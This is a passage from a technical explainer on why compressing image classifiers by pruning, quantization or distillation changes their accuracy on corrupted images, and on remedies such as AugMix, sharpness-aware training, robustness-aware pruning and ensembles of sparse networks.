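On the 15 main corruptions, the student trained with ordinary distillation classifies about 69% of test images correctly in both their clean and corrupted versions. It may classify others correctly only when they are corrupted, but these are at most 6% of the test set. Its corruption accuracy is therefore between 69% and 75%, and probably nearer 69%. The ResNet-18's corruption accuracy was 73.0% to 75.6% with five of the six pruning methods and 68.0% with the sixth, fine-tuning.

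Distillation therefore doesn't seem to beat good pruning at this size, and it may be a few points worse. But the two teams used different architectures and training recipes, and some of the pruned networks trained about ten times as long. The student's small size makes it faster on any chip, which isn't true of the pruned ResNet-18. Shen and colleagues compared distilled and pruned networks directly, but on photographs from different cameras instead of corrupted images.

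## Why would removing weights or precision change sensitivity to corruption?

Nobody has yet established why compression changes sensitivity to corruption. *A Winning Hand* states that it remains unclear why only some pruning methods produce robust networks, and why compression can improve robustness at all. Several candidate explanations differ on which images a compressed network should get wrong.

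| Explanation | What compression changes | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How strongly the network responds to fine detail | Effects concentrated on corruptions that add fine detail, such as noise |
| Capacity | The room for rare and difficult images | Losses that start with unusual images, grow with sparsity and are smaller in large networks |
| Regularization | The tendency of training to find solutions that generalize | Losses that other kinds of regularization can undo |
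| Accumulated error | The size of the disturbance inside the network | Larger losses wherever corruption has already made a decision close |

More than one of them could be true.

### Which frequencies disturb the network?

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each with one direction and one spatial frequency. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad shapes, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up the fine detail. A Fourier heatmap shows how much each pattern disturbs a classifier. The Livermore team made theirs from CIFAR-10 test images as follows:

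1. Choose one pattern, $U_{i,j}$.
2. Add it to every test image $X$ at a fixed strength $\varepsilon$, which gives $X_{i,j} = X + r\varepsilon U_{i,j}$. The sign $r$ is randomly +1 or −1, and each colour channel gets its own perturbation.
3. Record the share of images that the network misclassifies.
4. Repeat for every pattern, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

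The fixed strength makes the patterns comparable, whereas standard corruptions each mix many frequencies in different proportions. The team used strengths of 3, 4 and 6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 4 changes a typical pixel in a 32-by-32 image by about 0.125.

For Conv8, a small VGG-style network, the maps at 80% sparsity depend heavily on the pruning method. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning raised the error by up to 10 points at some frequencies. The two rewinding methods lowered the error mildly or moderately across much of the spectrum. Edge-popup and biprop, which prune a random network without training its weights, lowered the error at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 points at some.

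Pruning probably accounts for only part of those 50 points. The team trained the dense Conv8 with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but used the SGD optimizer with weight decay for the pruned versions. The dense baseline may therefore have been unusually fragile. This difference in training doesn't affect the comparison between pruning methods, or the maps for ResNet-18, whose dense version was also trained with SGD and weight decay. Rewinding, edge-popup and biprop also made ResNet-18 more resilient, but improved its accuracy on the standard corruptions by at most three points.

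Wu and colleagues removed frequencies from the test images of CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They compared dense networks with dynamically sparse ones, at 50% sparsity on the first two datasets and 10% on ImageNet. When they deleted the high frequencies, which blurs an image, the sparse networks were more accurate on all three datasets. When they deleted the low frequencies, which leaves little more than outlines, the two kinds of network did about equally well. The researchers conclude that dynamic sparse training makes a network depend less on fine detail, which would explain why its benefit is largest on noise.

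They also point to earlier work on aliasing, which happens when a network shrinks its feature maps. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, so a fine alternating pattern becomes a uniform bright patch that wasn't in the original. A network that passes on less fine detail has less of it to distort in this way.

However, removing fine detail doesn't test how a network handles false detail, since a network may classify images accurately without high frequencies and still make more errors when noise adds to them. The ResNet-18 maps also don't fit the explanation neatly, because at 90% sparsity the benefit of rewinding and pruning in several rounds was particularly visible near the centre, where the frequencies are low.

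Hooker and colleagues found heavy losses on noise at 90% sparsity. For the frequency account to explain these losses, heavy pruning would have to make the network depend more on fine detail, not less. A Fourier heatmap of their ResNet-50 would test this directly.

### Capacity for unusual images

Hooker and colleagues suggest that a dense network uses most of its weights to learn rare and difficult images. Pruning would then reduce accuracy only slightly on typical photographs but much more on unusual ones, including corrupted images.

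To find the images that pruning affects most, Hooker et al. trained 30 dense networks and 30 pruned ones and recorded the most common label each group gave each image. If the two labels differ, the image is a "pruning identified exemplar", as when most of the dense networks label a picture "paddle" and most of the pruned ones label it "canoe". The definition doesn't use the true label, so it also includes images that pruning corrects.

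At 90% sparsity, the most common label among 30 networks changed for 10.27% of the ImageNet test images, compared with 6.1% at 70% and 3.6% at 30%. Pruning doesn't cause all of these changes. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, but the most common label changed for 4.0% of images. Many of those images are probably close calls whose label would change between any two groups of 30 networks. Pruning to 90% sparsity therefore seems to add about six percentage points to a background rate of roughly four percent.

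The affected images are difficult for dense networks too, which classify only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. To find out why, the researchers had 85 people describe a random sample of 1,230 images, half of them affected by pruning, without telling them which half was affected.

| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Shows several objects that could each be the answer | 59.15% | 39.53% |
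| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Is corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Shows the object in abstract form, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |

Most of these images seem ambiguous rather than rare. A photograph of a canoe with a paddle in it is ordinary, but it has two reasonable labels.

The affected images were no more likely to be corrupted than the others, which weakens the argument that pruning should affect corrupted images because it affects unusual ones. If spare weights mainly protected a network against blur or low contrast, people should have found more of both among the affected images. However, the test was not very sensitive. With about 615 images in each group, the difference could easily be two points either way by chance. The "corrupted" category also included black-and-white pictures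 and those with frames or added text, and ordinary photographs rarely have damage as severe as that in ImageNet-C.

Other evidence for the capacity account is stronger, particularly the Livermore result that a wider ResNet-18 tolerates 95% sparsity better. But the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. At 95% sparsity, the same team's ResNet-18 was much more accurate on corrupted images after several rounds of rewinding than after fine-tuning, even though it had the same number of weights in both cases.

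### Close decisions

An ambiguous photograph and a foggy one may have something else in common, which is that the network only just prefers one label over another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, measured this from the feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ that a network computes just before its final layer. The final layer has one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each class, and the class with the largest product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ wins. For an image that the network correctly puts in class $i$, the margin is the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to the nearest boundary with another class:

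$$m = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot \mathbf{x}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}.$$

A misclassified image has a negative margin. The researchers also measured the length of $\mathbf{x}$ and the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and the weight vector of the correct class.

They then counted how many of 95 corrupted versions of each image (19 corruptions at five severities) the network classified correctly. They also counted how often the network classified the clean image correctly as they pruned it from 0% to 90% of its weights. On ImageNet, margin had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the first count, depending on the architecture, and 0.65 to 0.73 with the second. Small angles were about as good a predictor as margin, but length was a poor one.

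Some of this correlation is built in, because images the intact network already gets wrong have negative margins and mostly stay wrong. Still, the results suggest that pruning does more damage on corrupted images because pruning and corruption both shift the feature vectors. If fog has already moved an image halfway to the decision boundary, pruning needs to move it only half as far to change the label. The pruned network would then lose more accuracy in fog even if pruning had not made it especially sensitive to fog.

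Li and colleagues also compared three VGG16 networks that were all about 91% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. JPEG compression lowered accuracy to 72% for the dense network but only to 83% for a biprop network with 90% sparsity. They pruned the third network to the same sparsity and retrained it for 50 epochs, and it can be compared on pictures of trucks.

| Network | Trucks, clean | Trucks, JPEG |
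|---|---|---|
| Dense | 93.3% | 82.9% |
| Pruned and retrained | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| Biprop | 94.3% | 91.7% |

The researchers suggest that a network with fewer weights keeps less information about the input and so responds less to small disturbances. But the pruned and retrained network is only about two points better than the dense one on compressed trucks, and it had extra training. The biprop network's larger lead must have another cause. Its angles to the class vectors vary less from image to image, and JPEG compression changes them less. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, which is reasonable because they compared only one architecture on one corruption.

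### Lost regularization

A large network could fit its training images in many ways, most of which would fail on new images, but ordinary training tends to find one that generalizes. This tendency is called implicit regularization, and earlier work suggests that it gets stronger as the number of weights grows. Liebenwein and colleagues argue that pruned networks lose some of it and that explicit regularization, such as more varied training images, can take its place.

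To test this, they chose nine corruptions at random. Each time a training image came up, they applied one of the nine or left the image clean, with equal probability. They did this before pruning and during retraining, then tested the networks on the remaining corruptions.

When trained on a mix of clean and corrupted images, a ResNet20 could lose about 85% of its weights before its error on that mix rose noticeably above its unpruned parent's. An ordinarily trained ResNet20 can lose roughly the same share before its error on clean images rises noticeably. The pruned network has only about 40,000 weights but can handle corruption about as well as its parent if it trains on corrupted images, which is evidence that a simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain pruned networks' sensitivity to corruption.

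However, the prune potential was still much lower or varied widely between runs on some of the corruptions left out of training. The extra error on corrupted images still rose with sparsity, though less than before.

The test doesn't show that lost regularization caused the original fragility, because the researchers inferred the loss rather than measured it. Training on corrupted images would help anyway, because it teaches a network about corruption. The held-out corruptions also came from the same four families as the nine used in training (noise, blur, weather and digital), and the researchers suspect that very different corruptions would bring back more of the original problem. A cleaner test would add regularization unrelated to corruption, such as stronger weight decay, and check whether the pruned network recovers its robustness.

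Wu and colleagues use the same concept to explain the opposite result, arguing that dynamic sparse training adds implicit regularization. As evidence, they show a layer of a ResNet34 at 50% sparsity in which the missing weights cluster in particular channels, so the network is largely disconnected from some features. In the dense network, the weights in such channels are small but not zero.

Both groups could be right, because Wu and colleagues' networks are much less sparse than the ones that lost the most robustness. But if removing weights can either increase or reduce regularization, the explanation predicts very little until someone measures regularization independently.

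### How rounding error and noise add up

Part of the answer for quantization follows from simple assumptions. The derivation below uses invented numbers, and none of the experiments described so far measured these errors layer by layer.

Let $d_\ell$ be the difference, after layer $\ell$, between a quantized network's activations on a noisy image and a full-precision network's activations on the clean one. If the differences are small,

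$$d_\ell \approx J_\ell\, d_{\ell-1} + q_\ell,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the layer's slope (how strongly its output responds to a change in its input) and $q_\ell$ is the layer's own rounding error. For input noise $n$ and $L$ layers, this gives

$$d_L \approx J_L \cdots J_1\, n + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J_L \cdots J_{\ell+1}\, q_\ell.$$

Noise in the image passes through every layer, while each rounding error passes only through the layers after it. If every layer amplified errors by 20%, ten layers would multiply the noise by about six.

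Suppose instead that the layers neither amplify nor shrink errors, and that all the errors are independent. Rounding to levels a distance $s$ apart produces an error with a variance of about $s^2/12$. If the noise contributes a variance of $\sigma^2$, the total is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{L s^2}{12}.$$

Take ten layers, activations from 0 to 6, and $\sigma = 0.5$. The levels are 0.024 apart at 8 bits and 0.4 apart at 4 bits. Suppose also that the correct class leads by a score of 1 on a clean or noisy image but only 0.5 in fog, and that the error in this lead is normally distributed with the variance above. The chance of a wrong label is then:

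| Image | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Noisy | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Foggy | 0% | 0% | 8.5% |

At 4 bits, the rounding error is the same size on all three images, but it adds 0.3 points of error on the clean image, 3.0 on the noisy one and 8.5 on the foggy one. Noise and rounding partly cancel, because independent errors often point in opposite directions. Fog shrinks the lead but not the rounding error. This agrees with measurements of 4-bit ResNet-18s, which lost more accuracy in fog than on Gaussian noise. Other numbers could reverse the order, so the agreement is only suggestive.

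Unlike rounding, clipping always pushes activations in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose a layer's range ends at 6 and an activation is 5.5 on the clean image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes it past the limit 16% of the time, and clipping lowers its average value by 0.04. Doubling the noise makes the average reduction nearly five times as large. But clipping also limits the damage from a few extreme values, so it could make a network either more or less robust.

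Many networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales each channel with a mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ that are fixed after training:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta.$$

Here $a$ is the activation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Suppose $\mu = 2$, $v = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and the next step sets negative values to zero. On clean images, about half of the channel's values remain nonzero after this step. If fog lowers the channel's actual mean to 1 and its standard deviation to 0.5, only about 2% remain nonzero.

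This also happens in a full-precision dense network, so outdated statistics alone can't explain extra fragility. They would matter more after compression if pruning had removed channels that could have compensated for the silent one, or if a quantized layer had too few levels to represent the remaining signal.

### What the theory guarantees

*A Winning Hand* also includes a mathematical argument that small, robust networks exist. Take a dense network with depth $\ell$, width $w$ and bounded weights that has the desired accuracy and robustness. Then take a random network with two-valued weights, a depth of $2\ell$ and a width on the order of

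$$\frac{\ell w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \ell w \log\frac{\ell w}{\delta}.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the random network contains a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the dense network's by at most $\varepsilon$. This follows directly from an earlier theorem about pruning random networks.

The paper's formal corollary covers fully connected networks and bounds the difference between the subnetwork's and the dense network's outputs over the whole input space. If that space includes corrupted images, the two networks give nearly the same outputs on them, so the subnetwork is as robust as the dense network except on images where the decision is very close.

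But the theorem's guarantee requires a very wide random network. With ten layers, a width of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term alone is 100,000, so the random network would be about a thousand times as wide as the dense one (ignoring constant factors). The team proved that such a width is enough, but didn't determine how much is necessary. In the experiments, they found robust subnetworks inside the original architecture, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't explain why a sparse network would be more robust than the dense one it copies, or why rewinding would work better than fine-tuning.

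A second theorem concerns groups of networks trained on different kinds of altered images. It defines robustness as the average distance from a test image to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. For a single network $f$ trained on images from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and tested on corrupted images from $\mathcal{D}_c$, it reduces to

$$\left|\text{Rob}(\mathcal{D}_c, f) - \text{Rob}(\mathcal{D}, f)\right| \le W(\mathcal{D}_c, \mathcal{D}),$$

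where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This is a reason to train on images that resemble the expected corruptions. But the bound doesn't depend on the network at all, so it is the same for dense and sparse networks and can't explain a difference between them.

### Why does pruning do the most damage on noise?

Neither reduced capacity nor lost regularization obviously explains why compression would do more damage on noise than on fog or blur. Close decisions could explain it only if noise left more images near the decision boundary than other corruptions do. In Hooker and colleagues' results, the dense ResNet-50 is less accurate on zoom blur than on any of the three kinds of noise, yet pruning does much less additional damage on zoom blur. The frequency account does give a reason specific to noise, but the direct evidence comes from lightly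 pruned networks that improved on noise.

Averaging may be a better explanation, although it is again a derivation and not a measurement. Suppose a unit in a dense network detects a pattern by averaging $k$ inputs that all carry the same signal. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each input partly cancels, leaving a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. If pruning removes a share $s$ of the weights and retraining enlarges the rest to restore the output, the variance becomes

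$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-s)\,k}.$$

On a clean image, the pruned unit gives exactly the same output as it did before pruning. On a noisy image, the standard deviation of its error is 1.8 times as large at 70% sparsity and 3.2 times at 90%. A change in brightness or a uniform haze shifts all the inputs together, so averaging didn't remove it before pruning, and pruning doesn't make it worse.

This fits several of the measurements. The extra damage on noise grows slowly at first and then quickly. Quantization to 4 bits keeps most of the weights, so it preserves most of the averaging, and 4-bit networks lose little on Gaussian noise. Wide networks have more inputs to average over. A filter in the last stage of ResNet20 has 576 weights, of which about 58 would remain at 90% sparsity. The corresponding filter in WRN16-8, which lost hardly any robustness, has 4,608 weights, of which about 460 would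 remain.

The derivation probably exaggerates the effect because it assumes that all weights are equal, whereas real pruning methods usually remove the smallest weights, which contribute least to the averaging. The derivation also can't explain why dynamic sparse training improves accuracy on noise. At 10% sparsity, the formula gives only about a 5% increase in error, so a weaker response to fine detail could outweigh that increase.

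If pruning increases sensitivity to noise mainly by weakening averaging, the increase should be larger for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Noise of the same strength that varies smoothly across the image cancels less even in the dense network, so pruning should add less to its effect.

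## How can a network be compressed without losing corruption robustness?

Of the remedies researchers have measured, varied training images raise accuracy on corrupted images the most. They add 10 to 17 points for a ResNet-18 with 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10-C, where the best and worst pruning methods differ by less than 8 points. But they usually help dense networks about as much, so they don't by themselves close the accuracy gap between compressed and dense networks. Engineers can also choose more carefully which weights to remove, train the network to tolerate changes to its weights, combine several sparse networks, or adjust the network after deploying it.

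### Retraining on corrupted images

When Liebenwein and colleagues included corrupted images in training and retraining, most weight-pruned networks regained their lost prune potential, but results for filter-pruned networks were mixed. The first figure in each table cell is for ordinary training and covers all the corruptions. The second is for training with corrupted images and covers only the corruptions left out of that training.

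| Network | Weights: average | Weights: lowest | Filters: average | Filters: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 66.7% → 84.7% | 0% → 72.6% | 55.3% → 34.4% | 0% → 7.1% |
| ResNet56 | 82.3% → 91.3% | 4.6% → 87.8% | 64.8% → 77.1% | 0% → 67.3% |
| ResNet110 | 77.9% → 93.2% | 0% → 88.7% | 68.5% → 81.7% | 0% → 74.9% |
| VGG16 | 80.9% → 97.0% | 0% → 96.8% | 66.3% → 41.5% | 0% → 0% |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0% → 72.7% | 24.9% → 51.8% | 58.2% → 20.0% | 9.6% → 6.6% |
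| WRN16-8 | 95.7% → 97.0% | 90.0% → 96.8% | 75.7% → 64.8% | 36.6% → 24.4% |

With weight pruning, training on corrupted images raises the lowest potential in all six networks. On its worst corruption, ResNet20 can safely lose nearly three-quarters of its weights after this training, compared with none after ordinary training. With filter pruning, the same training lowers the average potential in four of the six networks.

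A lower prune potential doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because it compares a pruned network with its own parent. Training on corrupted images should make the parent more accurate on them and therefore harder to match. DenseNet22 can lose only about 20% of its filters even on the corruptions it trained on, so it probably needs most of them to handle so many kinds of image. Still, this remedy is least reliable for filter pruning, which is the method that speeds up a network on any chip.

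The paper's text mentions nine corruptions, but its list for CIFAR-10 has eight, with uncorrupted images as the ninth option.

| Family | Used in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse, shot | Gaussian |
| Blur | Motion, zoom | Defocus, glass |
| Weather | Snow | Brightness, fog, frost |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation | JPEG |

The corruptions left out of training come from the same four families as those included. Some also resemble corruptions from another family. Fog, for example, shrinks the differences between pixels, as low contrast does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that robustness carries over to unfamiliar corruptions. A harder test would leave all three kinds of noise out of training, especially since pruning does the most damage on noisy images. The engineer's camera may also be used in conditions that none of the 15 corruptions imitates, such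 as glare from headlights.

Training on corrupted images seems to help pruned networks more than dense ones. With ordinary training, the difference in excess error between a pruned network and its dense parent grew with sparsity. After training on corrupted images, the difference barely depended on sparsity, except in small networks such as ResNet20. The parents had the same training, so the pruned networks must have gained more on average.

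Training on corrupted images doesn't make the network larger or slower at classifying images. But the engineer has to know roughly which corruptions to expect, and can no longer use them to test the network's robustness to unfamiliar ones.

### AugMix and Gaussian noise

AugMix is a way of varying training images without using the test corruptions. It works like this:

1. Apply several short, random sequences of edits, such as rotations and colour changes, to a training image. The set of edits leaves out those that overlap with the standard corruptions.
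2. Blend the edited images with random weights, then blend the result with the original.
3. Repeat this to get a second altered version.
4. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar probabilities for all three images.

If $a_i(x)$ are the edited images, $w_i$ are random weights that add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the blended image is

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\, a_i(x).$$

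Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The loss is then

$$L = \text{CE}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar{p}),$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 12. The second term is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities for all three images.

*A Winning Hand* compares AugMix with a simpler method that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to training images with probability one half. The table shows corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a dense ResNet-18 and versions with 95% sparsity.

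| Network | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise | Gain from AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 73.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.0% | 85.4% | 81.1% | 17.4 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.0% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 14.2 |
| Weight rewinding | 74.3% | 89.7% | 86.0% | 15.4 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 14.0 |
| Edge-popup | 73.4% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 12.3 |
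| Biprop | 73.4% | 84.7% | 83.1% | 11.3 |

AugMix greatly improves all seven networks, but only the fine-tuned one gains more than the dense network. Without AugMix, fine-tuning caused the most hidden damage, with a loss 4.0 points larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. AugMix reduces this difference to 2.1 points. However, it removes a smaller share of the fine-tuned network's errors on corrupted images (54%) than of the dense network's (59%).

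Edge-popup and biprop benefit least from AugMix. Without augmentation, they are almost as accurate on corrupted images as the dense network, but with AugMix they are 3.5 and 4.5 points less accurate. At 80% sparsity, these gaps are only 0.8 and 1.4 points. Both methods only choose among random weights, which may leave a very sparse network less able to learn from varied images.

For some corruptions, the kind of augmentation matters more than sparsity. Training with Gaussian noise lowers the dense network's accuracy in fog from 88.2% to 81.9%, while AugMix raises it to 92.2%. The results are similar at 95% sparsity with learning rate rewinding, where accuracy in fog is 81.1% after training with noise and 93.3% with AugMix. On Gaussian noise, the sparse network does better after training with noise (91.7%) than with AugMix (79.2%). For the roadside camera, AugMix seems the better single choice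 because it improves accuracy on both fog and noise.

### Choosing which weights to remove

Augmentation can also influence which weights a pruning method keeps. Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021) tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*. They measured robustness by the plain average error on ImageNet-C images of those classes, although they call it mCE. They combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which alters photographs by passing them through an image-editing network whose weights are randomly disturbed.

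Hydra is a pruning method originally designed for networks that have to withstand adversarial attacks. It first trains the dense network, then freezes the weights and learns a score for each one, using the training loss to judge which weights the network needs. Finally, it removes the lowest-scoring weights and trains the rest. If the scoring phase includes altered images, a small weight that helps with noisy images can get a high score, whereas magnitude pruning would remove it.

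To measure the effect of scoring weights this way, they used augmentation in the first and last phases but switched it on or off in the scoring phase. The table shows how much switching augmentation on changed the error, in percentage points.

| Sparsity | Change in clean error | Change in error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| 90% | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| 95% | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 97.5% | +0.4 | −1.5 |

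The error on corrupted images falls at every sparsity, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy on clean images. This remedy doesn't apply to dense networks, because they keep all their weights. But its effect is much smaller than that of data augmentation during training, which cut a dense ResNet18's error on corrupted images from 50.7% to 28.0%. Adding a robust ResNet50 as a teacher lowered it further, to 26.0%.

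With augmentation in all three phases, Hydra could remove 90% of ResNet18's weights with little or no increase in error on corrupted images. Magnitude pruning could do the same, but Hydra did better at higher sparsity, and Hydra combined with distillation did best. Robustness fell much less than Hooker and colleagues found for an ordinary ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity. Augmentation probably explains part of the difference, but a task with 100 classes also needs fewer weights than one with 1,000.

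Hoffmann and colleagues also compared a pruned network with a distilled one that had almost the same number of weights. Removing half the weights of a robust ResNet50 raised its error on corrupted images from 20.6% to only 20.8%. A ResNet18 distilled from a robust ResNet50 with augmentation had an error of 26.0%. However, the robust ResNet50s used as teachers were trained on all of ImageNet. If the pruned network started from one of them, it may have benefited from more training data than the ResNet18. The ResNet18 would run faster than the pruned network on most chips.

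Removing whole filters was less successful, because the error on all the test sets rose quickly as more filters were removed, even with augmentation. This fits the mixed results from retraining on corrupted images. The researchers also widened three networks until they had twice as many weights, then pruned them back to their original size. This worked reasonably well for ResNet18 but failed for MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, perhaps because their designs are already compact.

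### Training for flat minima

Pruning and quantization both change a network's weights, so a network may tolerate them better if small weight changes hardly affect its loss. Suppose one network's loss near the end of training is $50w^2$ and another's is $w^2$, where $w$ is the distance of a weight from its best value. If compression moves the weight from its best value by 0.1, the first loss rises from 0 to 0.5, and the second rises to only 0.01. The second network is said to be in a flat minimum.

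Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat minima. Instead of minimizing the loss at the current weights $\theta$, it minimizes the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert e \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + e).$$

Each training step approximates this as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss at $\theta$.
2. Move a short distance uphill, to $\theta + \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
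3. Calculate the gradient there.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and use the second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

SAM takes about twice as much computation per training step, but it doesn't slow the finished network. A flat minimum makes the network less sensitive to changes in its weights, which doesn't guarantee robustness to corrupted images. The evidence linking the two comes mainly from experiments.

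*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) argues that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) prepares a network poorly for pruning. SAM makes a network tolerate small changes to its weights, but pruning removes many connections at once. Applying SAM after pruning is also a problem, because robustness played no part in selecting which connections to keep.

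Their method, C-SAM, varies the pruning mask instead of the weights. They first train the dense network on ordinary and altered images. They then freeze its weights and give each one a mask value between 0 and 1, with larger weights starting at higher values. During the search for a good mask $C$, they repeatedly add random noise to it:

$$C_\xi = \text{clamp}(C + \xi;\; 0, 1), \qquad \xi \sim \text{Uniform}(-\mu, \mu).$$

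The loss penalizes four things:

- different predictions from two noisy versions of the mask
- predictions that change too much when the image changes
- differences between the gradual mask and the final mask of zeros and ones
- large mask values, which keep too many weights active

The second penalty compares the largest change in any class probability with half the gap between the top two classes. If a network gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for bus, half the gap is 0.25. If fog changes each probability by less than 0.25, car stays above 0.45 and the others stay below it, so the predicted label can't change. After the search, the researchers remove the weights with the lowest mask values and fine-tune the rest.

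The table shows their CIFAR-10-C results for ResNet-18 with the larger of two sets of altered training images. S²-SAM is an earlier method that applies SAM after pruning.

| Method | Accuracy, 50% sparse | Certified accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 70% sparse | Certified accuracy, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 86.6% | 56% | 84.6% | 46% |
| Hydra | 86.4% | 64% | 84.5% | 49% |
| S²-SAM | 79.4% | 21% | 77.1% | 28% |
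| C-SAM | 92.7% | 82% | 91.8% | 67% |

The unpruned network has an accuracy of 93.3% and a certified accuracy of 86%.

Certified accuracy counts an image only if the researchers can show that the chance of a wrong label under the tested alterations is at most 0.1%. Suppose a network correctly classifies every altered version of 90 out of 100 images, and 99% of the altered versions of the other ten. Its average accuracy on altered images is 99.9%, but its certified accuracy is at most 90%. The measure suits an engineer who needs every vehicle's label to be stable, but it can't be compared with the corruption accuracies in other studies.

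The ordinary accuracies in the table seem to be for clean images, not corrupted ones. The unpruned ResNet-18 trained without altered images scores 93.0%, which is almost certainly its accuracy on clean images, since the dense ResNet-18 in *A Winning Hand* has a corruption accuracy of 73.7%.

He and Chen calculated certified accuracy from only 100 test images, so a score of 82% is uncertain by about eight points in either direction. C-SAM's lead over Hydra is large enough to be convincing, but at 50% sparsity C-SAM beats an established channel-pruning method by only three images (73 against 70) and is less accurate on clean images.

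The study may also understate how well the competing methods can perform. Its magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy by over six points. In *A Winning Hand*, the same architecture loses 0.5 points at 80% sparsity when it is fine-tuned after magnitude pruning. Training the competing networks better might therefore remove much of C-SAM's advantage. The comparison also omits AdaSAP, which alternates between pruning and SAM, because its code isn't public.

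He and Chen report that C-SAM networks can have a certified accuracy 8 to 27 points higher than unpruned networks on pictures of faces. For ResNet-18, the eight-point lead comes from comparing a C-SAM network trained on 4,000 altered images with an unpruned one trained on 1,000. When both are trained on 4,000, the lead is three points.

On CIFAR-10-C, C-SAM reduces the harm from pruning but doesn't eliminate it. It is unclear whether C-SAM helps sparse networks more than dense ones, because the study doesn't include a dense network trained with SAM or with the penalty on changing predictions. Training on altered images again has a much larger effect, raising the unpruned network's certified accuracy from 26% to 86%.

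### Several sparse networks instead of one dense one

Sparse networks take up so little storage that a device may have room for several. *A Winning Hand* therefore combines networks with different strengths, half trained with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. The simpler version averages the probabilities from all the networks for each image. The adaptive version uses only the half whose training images most resemble the current test images.

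To compare images, it uses their power spectra, which record how much of an image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail. The selection works like this:

1. Before deployment, take 5,000 images altered with AugMix and 5,000 altered with noise.
2. Calculate each image's power at every frequency, averaged over all directions. Take the reciprocal of each value and scale the resulting list to length 1.
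3. Do the same for a batch of 100 test images and average their lists.
4. Find the stored list closest to this average.
5. If it comes from an AugMix image, use the AugMix networks. Otherwise, use the noise networks.

If $F(X_i)$ is the list of reciprocals for a stored image and $F(Y_j)$ the list for one of $M$ test images, the distance to each set of stored images is

$$d = \min_i \left\lVert \frac{F(X_i)}{\lVert F(X_i)\rVert} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{F(Y_j)}{\lVert F(Y_j)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

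Taking the reciprocal gives more weight to fine detail. Suppose a clear photograph has powers of 100, 10 and 1 at low, medium and high frequencies, and noise adds 1 to each. The noise raises the low-frequency power by 1% and doubles the high-frequency power. The smallest power has the largest reciprocal, so the doubling becomes easy to detect.

On CIFAR-10-C, this sends at least 97% of noisy images to the noise networks, and all images with fog, snow or low contrast to the AugMix networks. It makes mistakes on images with frost or JPEG compression. For example, it sends every JPEG-compressed image to the AugMix networks, although the noise networks usually do slightly better on them.

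The table shows results for WideResNet-18 with learning rate rewinding at 95% sparsity. Storage counts only the surviving weights.

| Networks | Storage | Corruption accuracy, all networks | Corruption accuracy, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dense, AugMix | 179 MB | 89.3% | – |
| 1 sparse, AugMix | 9 MB | 90.8% | – |
| 2 sparse | 18 MB | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| 4 sparse | 36 MB | 92.4% | 92.5% |
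| 6 sparse | 54 MB | 92.7% | 92.75% |

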